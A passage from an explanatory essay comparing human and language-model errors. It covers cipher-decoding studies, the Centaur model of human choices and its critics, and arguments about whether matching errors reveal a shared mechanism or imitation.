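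GPT-4's accuracy at decoding text depends on how probable the answer is, even when it writes out the steps, which ought to help because each letter can be decoded separately. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time and then write the whole string. Some were ordinary words like "mariner" and others were nonsense like "xcbrouw". Accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on the answer's probability. Differences in tokenisation are unlikely to explain the results, since every string consisted of two tokens.

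The written steps show where some of the errors arose. If a model decodes the letters S, T, A and Z, it should answer "STAZ", but it may write "STAY" instead. The table shows how often GPT-4's answer departed from its steps in this way for a shift of 4, with 100 strings of each kind:

| Right answer | Steps right but answer wrong | Steps wrong but answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Likely string | 7 of 26 | 34 of 74 |
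| Unlikely string | 14 of 21 | 1 of 79 |

When the right answer was unlikely, GPT-4 turned two thirds of its correct decodings into wrong answers at the last step. The same tendency toward likely text corrected almost half of its faulty decodings when the right answer was likely. A general lack of skill with ciphers would not produce this pattern. GPT-4 could also do the arithmetic, since it was nearly perfect at an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters.

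Some of its other errors would be less surprising in a person. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then rose again as the shift approached 25, where going one letter forward is quicker than going 25 back. People who count through the alphabet would presumably also make more slips on longer counts.

### How much remains in reasoning models

In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely ones. The model also tended to write a longer chain of thought when the answer was unlikely.

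With o1, accuracy mostly stopped depending on how common the task was, but partly because the tests had become too easy. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also did better at rot-13 than at rot-12 when the messages were not very likely. Sometimes o1's chain of thought was longer for the rarer task even though its accuracy was about the same. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

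Tests from 2025 show the same preference for real words in other models. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025), GPT-4o decoded every message made of English words at a shift of 3, but only 28% of messages made of nonsense words. At a shift of 9, the figures were 68% and 32%. The probability of the output can't be the only cause, because GPT-4o also did better with English words when encoding at a shift of 3, where the correct output is gibberish either way. It encoded 64% of the English messages correctly and 4% of the nonsense ones. GPT-4o may have memorised how some common words look in this cipher, and nonsense words may also split into tokens that are harder to encode.

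Musawi and Lu's tests of two reasoning models suggest why unlikely answers lead to longer chains of thought. When decoding a message that was nonsense, Alibaba's QwQ-32B repeatedly questioned its answer and reached its token limit without giving one. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote that its output "does not make sense in English", but it eventually gave the right answer. Musawi and Lu tried only one such message on DeepSeek-R1, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. In *CipherBank* (2025), a larger test that included o1 and DeepSeek-R1, all the models made many errors on names in two of the ciphers. This fits the same explanation, because names are harder to guess than ordinary words.

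The 2026 evidence is more mixed. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on simple tasks using English words and random strings. Of 197 comparisons between the two, 25 showed a clear difference, and random strings were easier in 23 of those. Tokenisation seems to be the main reason, because English words have more letters per token and the model receives only the token, not its letters. Without a chain of thought, accuracy at counting the letters of an English word fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. With a chain of thought, it fell only from 100% to 75%. These results show that unfamiliar input isn't always harder, and that a test of probability has to control for tokenisation. They don't contradict the cipher results, since the answer is a number whether the string is English or random.

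A chain of thought also improves counting. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), it raised models' accuracy at counting target items in long passages by 28 to 63 percentage points across 12 comparisons. The study varied the size of the count rather than how common the number is in text, so it doesn't establish whether the earlier peaks at round numbers remain.

Rare tasks also do not always produce longer chains. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), models checked their work too little on sums in unusual number systems, such as 6 + 3 in base 7, where the answer is 12. They did better when an opening word such as "Okay" led them to check more. Nor does a longer chain necessarily mean that people would find an item hard. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people judged how likely various conclusions were. Chain length had a correlation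 of at best 0.50 with how much people disagreed, and only 0.25 with how long they took.

Together, these tests suggest that reasoning training shrinks both effects, and that part of what remains appears in the length of the chain of thought rather than in accuracy. None of the tests repeats the full cipher experiment on the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is uncertain.

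### People also read what they expect

One objection is that people also do better when the output is likely. Most readers understand "prbolem" at once and easily overlook a misprint in a familiar word. Assuming that a word is a real one usually works, because nearly all the words we read are.

Some models make a very similar mistake when they copy text from an image. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, scrambled the inner letters of some words in printed pages and asked 15 systems to transcribe them. The share of scrambled words that a system turned back into the original word varied enormously:

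| System | Scrambled words restored |
|---|---|
| Traditional text-recognition software | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.65% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.35% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 58.63% |

Traditional character-recognition software has no language model, so its 0% rewriting rate supports the idea that expectations about text cause the rewriting. But Gemini-3-Flash has such expectations and still copied the text faithfully. The researchers also examined the internal states of another model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and found that it rewrote a word only when its state for the scrambled version stayed close to its state for the original. Models can also rewrite inconsistently. In *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical documents from Uruguay, a Qwen model corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes".

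Lee and colleagues compared the rewriting to human reading but did not test people, so we can't say whether the effect is larger in people or in language models. The results of such a test would depend heavily on the instructions, because someone who reads for meaning will miss many errors that a careful copyist would catch.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested people and GPT models on puzzles about patterns in strings of letters, including unfamiliar versions that reordered the alphabet or replaced it with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while GPT models did much worse with the unfamiliar ones. On some harder puzzles, people's accuracy also dropped substantially when symbols replaced letters. So people seem to apply a rule to new material better than those models did, at least on easy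 problems.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that people would show smaller effects on their tasks too, because people can hold an explicit rule in mind and apply it to any shift. They did not test this, and they note that people also do better at practised tasks and read likely sentences more easily.

### What would set models apart

To show that these errors come from something people lack, researchers would have to give people the same tests and find that they fail differently. Showing that models do better on likely messages than on unlikely ones would not be enough, since people may well do the same. The most promising error to test is the one at the last step, where GPT-4 had already written the right letters. An experimenter could give people a column of correctly decoded letters and ask them to write the word. If they nearly always copied "STAZ" correctly, while a model often wrote "STAY",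 the difference would be much harder to attribute to ordinary reading habits.

To test whether the training text is the cause, researchers could train two models on text that differs only in whether rot-12 or rot-13 is the common cipher, and see whether the peak in accuracy moves. People who practised rot-12 would probably improve at it too, so a moving peak would explain the models' errors without showing that those errors differ from human ones. It also would not show that next-word prediction in particular is responsible. McCoy and colleagues expect any system that models the distribution of text to be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, so isolating the effect of next-word prediction would require comparing models trained on the same text with different objectives.

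## Models trained or prompted to err like people

The models in the cipher tests, and in most of the experiments before them, made their errors without being asked to. Researchers also produce human-like errors on purpose, either by training a model on records of what people did, as Yoshida and colleagues did with reading times, or by telling it to answer as a person would. We know part of the reason for the match in these cases, so they show how closely a model can resemble people by copying them.

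### How Centaur learned to predict people

The most ambitious attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They intended it to predict what people do in any experiment that can be described in words.

The researchers built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and collected a dataset called Psych-101 to train it. The dataset contains transcripts of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. Each transcript gives the instructions, then what one participant saw, chose and was told at each step. The researchers left Llama's weights unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained these to predict only the tokens for people's choices, whether or not those choices were sensible.

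They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. The measure was the average surprisal of people's choices, with natural logarithms:

misfit = average of −ln P(the choice the person made)

The researchers also tried experiments that differed from those in the training data. They compared their model with the original Llama and with cognitive models, which are formulas that psychologists have written for particular kinds of experiment.

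| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Treasure hunt with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with three options, not in the training data | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A misfit of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a probability of about e^(−0.44) = 0.64 to what the person chose, compared with 0.56 for Llama. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. But Llama had nearly matched them on average before it was trained on any of this data, so some of Centaur's resemblance to people came from Llama's earlier training.

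The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists usually fit such models to one person's choices and then predict that person's later choices. In this comparison, the cognitive models had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to.

Binz and colleagues also report that training Centaur on people's choices made its internal states more similar to brain activity. Those states predicted brain scans of 94 people playing the treasure game consistently better than Llama's did. In a second test, with scans of five people reading sentences, the correlation rose by only 0.007, which was barely significant. Better predictions show that a model's states contain information related to the brain activity, but not that the model and the brain process that information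 in the same way.

### What the predictions depend on

Centaur might predict choices well without using much information about the experiment, because someone who has pressed the same key ten times will probably press it again, whatever the task is.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the participant's choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted people better than the cognitive models on all four tasks with no instructions or with the misleading order, and on two tasks with only the choices. It did worse under all three conditions than with the full transcript, so it used some of what they had removed. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and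 relies on superficial statistical cues.

The misleading order is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the rest of the transcript showed that the participant wasn't pressing J every time. A model trained to predict that participant should ignore the order even if it fully understands it.

The test in which Centaur was given only people's choices is more worrying. Xie and Zhu's *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* likewise found that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in the order of people's choices. Centaur could beat cognitive models even when it had no task description, but it did worse than them on some other tasks when the earlier choices were missing.

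Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, and took eight of these through 27 experiments with parts of the transcripts missing. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

retention = (misfit of guessing − misfit with altered transcript) / (misfit of guessing − misfit with full transcript)

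With two options, guessing has a misfit of ln 2 = 0.69. If a model's misfit rises from 0.44 to 0.48 when the instructions are missing, its retention is 0.21 / 0.25 = 0.84. That happens to be the average they found:

| What the model received | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague wording such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| Earlier choices and a list of allowed answers | −0.26 |

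So these models did rely on what participants saw and were told. The earlier studies' success with choices alone seems limited to certain tasks.

The negative figures mean that the models did worse than guessing. A model that lacked information and allowed for this would do no worse than guessing, so these models were confidently wrong, perhaps because they had never seen such vague transcripts in training. Some of the drop may therefore come from the strange wording rather than the missing information. Training new models on the vague transcripts would separate the two effects. The tests also used models of up to 14 billion parameters, not Centaur itself, although several of them predicted people's behavior about as well as Centaur did.

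Binz and colleagues had not answered Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's criticism when it published its report. Some of them later returned to Centaur in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), which introduces Psych-201, a dataset 3.5 times as large. Centaur predicted people's behaviour on new tasks from this dataset better than the original Llama did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This is evidence that Centaur did not simply memorise the experiments it was trained on, but it doesn't show which cues Centaur used.

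On 18 experiments from Psych-201, Oh and Gobet got less encouraging results. Only three of their fourteen models did better than a Qwen3-14B with no training on human choices, though most of the fourteen were much smaller.

### Predicting a choice and acting alone

A model can predict a person's next choice well and still behave unlike a person when it makes all the choices itself. Suppose someone picks the left-hand slot machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and picks the right-hand one 50 times. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule makes every choice after a first pick on the left, it never switches to the right-hand machine, even after the left-hand one stops paying.

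Namazova and colleagues gave Centaur a task like this, in which the better machine changed halfway through. Centaur predicted the choices of a simple learning formula better than Llama did. When it then played by itself, with its own choices fed back into the prompt, it switched machines less clearly than Llama did, and in some runs it never switched.

A similar gap appeared in a task where participants get either one free choice or six. People explore more when they have six, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a cognitive model did, but it did not explore more with six when it made its own choices. In a card-sorting game that was not in its training data, where the hidden rule changes without warning, it made many more errors than people, both by sticking to the old rule and by abandoning the right one.

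Binz and colleagues had reported much better results for the task with one or six choices. In their simulations, Centaur earned about as much as people (54.12 points versus 52.78) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues instead measured how often Centaur picked the better machine at each stage. Two players can earn similar totals in different ways, so both results could be right.

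Such gaps can arise because a model predicting a person's choices always has that person's real earlier choices in its prompt. If it makes a poor prediction, the next prompt still contains what the person actually chose. When the model plays alone, its mistakes stay in the transcript and influence its later choices.

### Forgetting with the answer still in view

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and so behaves in wildly implausible ways when an experimenter makes simple changes. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics have pointed to Centaur recalling far too many digits and having superhuman reaction times.

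Binz and colleagues found that people took longer over choices where Centaur's predictions were less certain, and that Centaur's uncertainty predicted response times better than Llama's did. A model can evidently predict which choices people make slowly without being affected by whatever slows them down.

The digit result is more surprising, because Psych-101 includes a digit-span experiment, in which people repeat increasingly long lists of digits. But such tests usually stop soon after a participant begins to fail, so the training data probably contains few examples of people attempting very long lists. Centaur could therefore have predicted the recorded answers well without learning that human memory has a limit.

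People can hold only about four chunks of information in working memory, where a chunk may be a single digit or a familiar group of digits. A language model can refer back to every token in its context, so when someone tells it to forget like a person, it has to produce an error while the right digits are still available.

Wang and colleagues tested how well models can do this. They gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and used three kinds of prompt. One only described the task, another told the model to act as a participant in a psychology experiment, and the last added that people have limited memory and make mistakes. They scored each model by how closely its range of scores matched people's:

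human-likeness = 1 − average gap between the two sets of scores, ranked from lowest to highest

For example, if a model recalls 20 digits in every run and people average 6.88, its human-likeness on a task scored from 0 to 20 is 1 − 13.12 / 20 = 0.34.

Telling the models to act as participants did not change how human-like they were on the digit task, and the reminder about limited memory helped only a few of them. But showing GPT-5.4 the complete answers of five people on the same task made its scores clearly more human-like, both for digits and for recognising repeated words. Examples from one of these tasks did not help with the other, although both test working memory. A real memory limit would affect both tasks, so GPT-5.4 seems to have learned how people score on a particular test rather than how to act as though its memory were limited.

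The researchers also used software to limit the model to four short notes about what it had read, and it then had to answer from the notes alone. This made the scores much more human-like on several tasks. On the digit task, the largest gain was 0.61.

Yet the errors were still different, even on lists that both people and models got wrong. As mentioned earlier, 87% of the wrong lists from models reminded about limited memory had the right length, compared with 55% of people's. The models with notes had a different problem and often left off the end of the list. Wang and colleagues also measured how often a digit was wrong when the digit before it was wrong:

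| | Next digit also wrong |
|---|---|
| People | 71.2% |
| Models reminded about limited memory | 56.1% |
| Models limited to four notes | 94.1% |

People's errors tend to come in runs, perhaps because losing one digit shifts the rest out of place. The reminded models more often changed a single digit and got the following ones right. When a model cuts a list short, every position after the cut is wrong, which would explain the very high figure for the models with notes. Two systems can therefore have similar memory spans and fail on the same lists but lose the information in quite different ways.

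### Telling a model to be an ordinary person

A model told to answer as a person can be both too accurate and too uniform. In the digit task, people's spans typically range from about five to nine digits, but all nine models recalled every list up to the maximum of twenty, even when told to act as participants. A prompt can also make an error larger than it is in people. When Bose named the experiment in the prompt, gpt-oss-120B went from showing almost no framing effect to showing a larger one than people do.

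More detail about a person doesn't seem to help models predict that person's choices much. In the Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues put an interview before each transcript, covering facts such as the participant's age, gender, nationality and education. This changed how well models predicted the participant's choices by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, a negligible amount. The interview made little difference even in studies of development, where age is known to matter. The transcripts already contained the participant's earlier choices, which may be more informative than their age. Such descriptions might still help when a model has no other information about the person, or when the aim is to match the average of a group.

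The same study found that base models predicted people better than post-trained versions did. The gap was small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it was larger in newer generations of Qwen. The post-trained models' most probable answers also matched people's less often, so the gap cannot be wholly due to these models giving nearly the same answer every time while people vary. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites human habits that the base model had learned. This is a problem for anyone who uses an ordinary chatbot as a stand-in for a person, because nearly all chatbots have had such training.

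In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schroeder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded questions in ways that greatly changed their meaning. The models' answers, including Centaur's, then differed notably from people's. A model that matches people on the original wording may have learned what people usually say to similarly worded questions.

### What a good fit allows

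Centaur's results justify using it to predict choices in experiments similar to those it was trained on, as long as it is given the participant's earlier choices. They don't justify replacing participants with it, because it would then have to generate choices without that information. They also don't explain why people choose as they do. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Pirolli and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur as a step towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". According to Orr and colleagues, Binz and colleagues first presented Centaur as a true unified model of human cognition but tempered this claim on publication. The published Centaur paper leaves the unified theory to future research.

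A model that predicts people's choices without explaining them can still help researchers find an explanation. People's choices are partly random, so no theory can predict them all, and it is hard to know whether a wrong prediction comes from a flaw in the theory or from that randomness. Oh and Gobet suggest using models like Centaur to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable. If the model predicts a choice that the theory misses, the theory has left something out.

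Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. They gave DeepSeek-R1 the data, and it generated a rule of picking the product with more positive ratings and following the most reliable expert if there was a tie. On a standard measure of misfit that penalises complicated models, the rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 (lower is better), so the rule left a good deal unexplained.

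They then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers changed the rule so that it weighed the number of ratings against the reliability of the experts, and its score fell to 71.7, about as good as Centaur's. Anyone can also read the rule and see how it explains people's choices. Because the researchers adjusted it after looking at the data, it still needs a test on new participants.

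To explain an error, a theory has to name a process that would produce it and predict something else that the process would do. The model with four notes does this better than Centaur, although it imitates people less well. Its explanation is that people forget because they can store only a few summaries, which predicts particular kinds of mistake. People's lists did not contain those mistakes in the same proportions, so at least this version of the idea is wrong.

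## The arguments over shared mechanism and imitation

When a model makes a human-like error that nobody trained or told it to make, the reason for the match is less clear than in Centaur's case. The error is stronger evidence of a mechanism shared with people if a model that worked differently would be less likely to make it.

### How far a match should change belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For two competing readings of an error, it is:

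new odds = old odds × P(match | shared mechanism) / P(match | imitation)

The formula works only if the readings are mutually exclusive, so "imitation" here means that the model learned the error from text and produces it by a process unlike the human one.

Suppose a model accepts bad arguments when their conclusions are believable. To use invented numbers, say the probability of this bias is 0.95 if the model shares a reasoning mechanism with people and 0.90 if it only imitates them. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06, so someone who thought the two explanations equally likely would raise the probability of a shared mechanism from 50% to about 51%.

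Suppose the model's errors also rise and fall with people's across twenty conditions. This graded pattern might have a probability of 0.50 under a shared mechanism and 0.05 under imitation. The ratio is 10, which would raise the probability of a shared mechanism from 50% to 91%. The graded pattern is less likely than the simple bias under either explanation, but it is much better evidence because imitation would so rarely produce it.

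If the graded pattern has a probability of 0.40 under the common-problem reading, someone who started with equal belief in all three readings would end up at 53% for a shared mechanism, 42% for a common problem and 5% for imitation. The pattern would nearly rule out imitation but only slightly favor a shared mechanism over a common problem.

Several matches between human and model errors are separate evidence only if they don't follow from one another. In transitive inference, one simple rule for updating values produced three of the human effects, so multiplying three likelihood ratios would greatly overstate the evidence. The probabilities in each ratio are also judgements, and a researcher who hasn't thought of a good rival explanation will underestimate how likely a match is without a shared mechanism.

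### Tests that a false claim would fail

In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), the philosopher Deborah Mayo makes a related argument without assigning probabilities to the readings. She argues that agreement with the data is poor evidence for a claim if the test was very unlikely to expose the claim's flaws. Looking for the simple bias is a test of this kind, since a model that only imitated people would pass it 90% of the time.

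Mayo describes a better test, in which people and image-recognition networks learned to sort objects made of several parts. The categories depended on how the parts were arranged, such as which part was above another. Both did well at first. When the experimenters swapped the parts' positions, people changed their answers but the networks did not, so the networks had apparently learned the parts and ignored the arrangement.

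Large benchmarks can hide such differences. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) criticise Brain-Score, which ranks image networks by how well they predict the behaviour and brain activity of people and monkeys. Some of its data come from experiments that compared photographs with line drawings to test how much networks rely on shape. Brain-Score averages over both kinds of image, so a network can score well without responding to the change from one to the other as people do. Bowers and colleagues instead want models to explain the results of many different kinds of controlled experiment, because fewer mechanisms can explain them all.

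Bowers also complains, in a comment on Mayo's post, that journals prefer studies that find similarities. *Nature* declined to publish his group's criticism of Centaur, a model that could often recall 256 digits. One reason was that Centaur's developers had accepted that it was not a theory and should not be expected to work in extreme situations. Bowers replied that it is hardly extreme to expect a model of human memory to have a limited memory. These examples come from one side of the dispute and can't show how common the problem is. But if journals do filter out mismatches, a published match is likely whichever explanation is correct, so it is weaker evidence for any of them.

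### What follows from similar behaviour

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that researchers often wrongly infer that a model works as people do because its behaviour resembles theirs. A model that works as people do should behave like them, but a model that works differently may do so too. The inference commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet, when someone may have washed it.

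Their example is two clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Either one perfectly predicts the time shown on the other, but nobody could learn about the clockwork by studying the chip.

Guest and Martin also accuse researchers of applying their rule only when it helps their case. Researchers infer that a network works like people when it behaves like them, but if tiny changes to a picture make the same network call a panda a gibbon, they tend to say that it needs different training rather than infer that it works differently.

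However, an argument can be deductively invalid and still provide reasonable evidence. A wet street makes it more likely that it has rained. Guest and Martin accept that deductive rules are the wrong tool for inductive problems. The choice of test matters, as the clock example shows. Comparing the times on the two clocks can't distinguish their mechanisms, because both should show the same time, but if nobody winds either clock for a month, only the clockwork one should stop.

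The same caution applies to inferences from models to people, such as the argument that people probably reason by matching patterns because models do. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) is named after the biased belief that human thought works like a language model. Capraro accepts that people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, and objects only to treating similar language as sufficient evidence of a similar mind. There is no direct evidence yet of how common LLMorphism is.

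### Competence, performance and equal treatment

Cognitive scientists call what a system knows its competence and what it does its performance. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should ask whether competence or performance explains a difference between people and machines. Babies, for example, drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

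Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. In one experiment, people labeled strange patterns using only the labels available to an image network. The network had called one pattern a crossword puzzle, which seems absurd, but people chose the network's labels more often than chance would predict, so the network's limited options explain part of the error. Other differences remain when people and machines have the same options. Given the same two answers to choose from as people, nine networks of that period did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task that is trivial for people.

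Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers readily suspect that a language model with a good score lacks the ability being tested, but seldom that a model with a bad score has it. With people, they consider both possibilities. Under this double standard, a human error is treated as a slip, while the same error by a model is taken to show that it can't do the task. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* identifies another unfair practice, scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. The obvious remedy is to give people the same test.

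Millière and Rathkopf describe three things that can hide a model's ability:

- The task may demand something irrelevant. Some models give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied" but do worse when a prompt asks which sentence is better.
- The model may have too little computation. One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. It preferred "jars" after a few internal steps and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more.
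- Another process may interfere. Small networks trained on a type of addition can learn a general method while memorised answers still disrupt their performance.

In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues reported that people were better than language models at matching distant subjects and verbs in sentences with nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2023 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

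Lampinen's result undermines a claimed difference in ability between people and models, but it doesn't establish that they share a mechanism. Equal treatment removes one explanation for unequal scores. Even with equal scores, people and models may solve the task in different ways, and the examples may have helped the models differently from how practice helped people.

Treating an error as a slip, rather than as a sign of not knowing the grammar, can even count against a shared mechanism. People probably fail on deeply nested sentences because they can't hold all the nouns in memory. A language model doesn't have this limit, so if it fails on the same sentence, it probably does so for a different reason.

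Another danger is that a defender can find an excuse for any failure. When GPT models struggled with letter puzzles that used a reordered alphabet, Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool such as a program. This reply is good only if the models succeed once they have help with counting. The blog essay *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* makes a similar complaint about the defence that everyone makes errors, because what matters is which errors people and models make and in what patterns.

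### Rules that make scepticism too easy

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real ability if it uses a different strategy from people. A general method for adding would count as an ability to add even if no person used it, whereas a table of memorised sums would not, because it would fail on new sums. So evidence that a model makes a human error by a different process from people counts against a shared mechanism, but does not show that the model is incompetent.

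In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro criticises people who redescribe every success as imitation. The trap has three parts: a prior belief that something cannot have an ability, behaviour that would normally be evidence of the ability, and a way to explain away any such behaviour. Gilestro asks sceptics to state in advance what would change their minds. Their criterion must be testable, and meeting it must also count as evidence of the ability in a person or an animal.

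An experiment with bumblebees shows how such a criterion can work. Bees watched another bee roll a distant ball to a target for a reward. On their own turn, they rolled the nearest ball instead. If they had simply been copying, they would have rolled the distant ball, so they had learned something more general.

Gilestro mainly asks whether models are intelligent, but the demand for predictions is useful here too. If "the model got it from text" can explain any human-like error, including patterns nobody has written down, the imitation reading no longer makes predictions. Supporters of a shared mechanism face the same demand when they attribute every mismatch to poor training.

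Some cautious rules are worse than unhelpful. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, examines the rule that behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect the ability. One such reason might be that the system's words are connected to things in the world. With some natural assumptions, the rule implies that failing a test is better evidence of this connection than passing. These invented probabilities follow the rule:

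| Test result | Has the ability, if connected | Has the ability, if not connected | Is connected | Has the ability overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Fail | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Passing makes the ability more likely whether or not the system has the connection. But under the rule, the overall probability of the ability must be the same after a pass and a fail, here 0.35. Both can be true only if the connection is more common among systems that fail than among those that pass. Rushing points out that a trash can that doesn't answer questions would then be more likely to have the connection than an undergraduate who answers them.

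Rushing argues that treating behaviour as very weak evidence leads either to the same problem or to the belief that sophisticated behaviour is very common. A sceptic can avoid this by giving up the general rule and judging each result separately. For example, a sceptic can reasonably say that belief bias barely helps decide between two readings because both predict it.

### How much imitation can explain

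The imitation reading works best for wrong answers and widespread misconceptions, and less well for reading times and small differences in difficulty.

Difficulty can still leave indirect traces in text, for instance if writers avoid sentences that readers find confusing. Researchers who say that an effect is absent from text should therefore look for such traces before ruling out imitation.

Imitation can also produce something close to a shared mechanism. Suppose a model's training text includes the homework of children who always take the smaller digit from the larger one. They write 52 − 38 = 26 instead of 14, because 5 − 3 = 2 and 8 − 2 = 6. A model that had only memorised this answer could not predict what the same children would write for 71 − 46, but one that had learned their method would correctly predict 35.

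Training a model to predict new errors therefore rewards it for representing what causes them. The same blog essay makes the general point that a system can acquire one capacity while being trained for another. If the model then subtracts by the children's method, it has learned the error from text but also makes it through the same process they do. So evidence that an error came from text is not always evidence against a shared mechanism.

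Still, a model can represent the cause of an error without being affected by it, just as a sober novelist can write convincing dialogue for a drunk character. Centaur's uncertainty likewise predicted how long people took to choose, although nothing comparable was slowing Centaur down. A model that has learned the children's method might use it only when the text seems to come from a child. Researchers could test this by changing who seems to have written the prompt, for example to a mathematician. If the error disappears, the model is probably predicting what a particular kind of writer would write. If the error remains, the result is less clear, because the model may have learned to make it whoever the writer seems to be.

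### The best case for a common problem

The common-problem reading is strongest when the error is a by-product of a good strategy. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) uses vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis to describe the underlying idea that two systems can solve the same problem with different representations and methods.

Imagine two devices that estimate the lengths of objects from unreliable readings. The objects are 10 cm long on average, and the readings vary around the true length about as much as the objects vary around 10 cm. With bell-shaped variation, the best estimate is halfway between the reading and the average:

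best estimate = (reading + 10) / 2

One device uses this formula. The other remembers thousands of earlier objects and averages the true lengths of those that gave similar readings. For a reading of 14 cm, both estimate about 12 cm. If the object is in fact 14 cm long, both make the same error of about 2 cm, even though they work differently and neither has copied the other.

The error also changes with the problem. If both devices learn from objects that average 20 cm, they will estimate 17 cm from a reading of 14 cm, and will now overestimate the same object. An account based on the problem can predict this change without describing either mechanism.

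The two devices give different estimates for an unusual reading. Suppose both have learned from the original objects and have never had a reading above 20 cm. For a reading of 40 cm, the formula gives 25 cm. The device with the stored examples estimates about 15 cm, because its closest examples have readings near 20 cm. Behaviour outside the familiar range therefore reveals more about the mechanism than a match on familiar problems, which may reflect the problem instead.

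This reading also has a weakness, since it is easy to invent a problem for which almost any error would be sensible. Researchers need to measure the statistics of the problem first and then predict the error from them. They also need to show that people and models face the same problem in the relevant respect, because models learn to predict text, while people also predict sensations, movements and the state of their own bodies.

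### Evidence that would separate the readings

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues argue that a match in one model shows at most that such a match is possible. To find out what causes it, researchers have to compare models that differ in some relevant way. These are rough expectations for five results that would help:

| Result | Shared mechanism | Imitation | Common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model shows a human effect that has left no trace in text | likely | unlikely | likely, if the problem predicts it |
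| The error disappears when researchers remove human errors from the training text | possible | likely | unlikely |
| The error changes with the statistics of the problem, though the text contains no human errors | possible | unlikely | likely |
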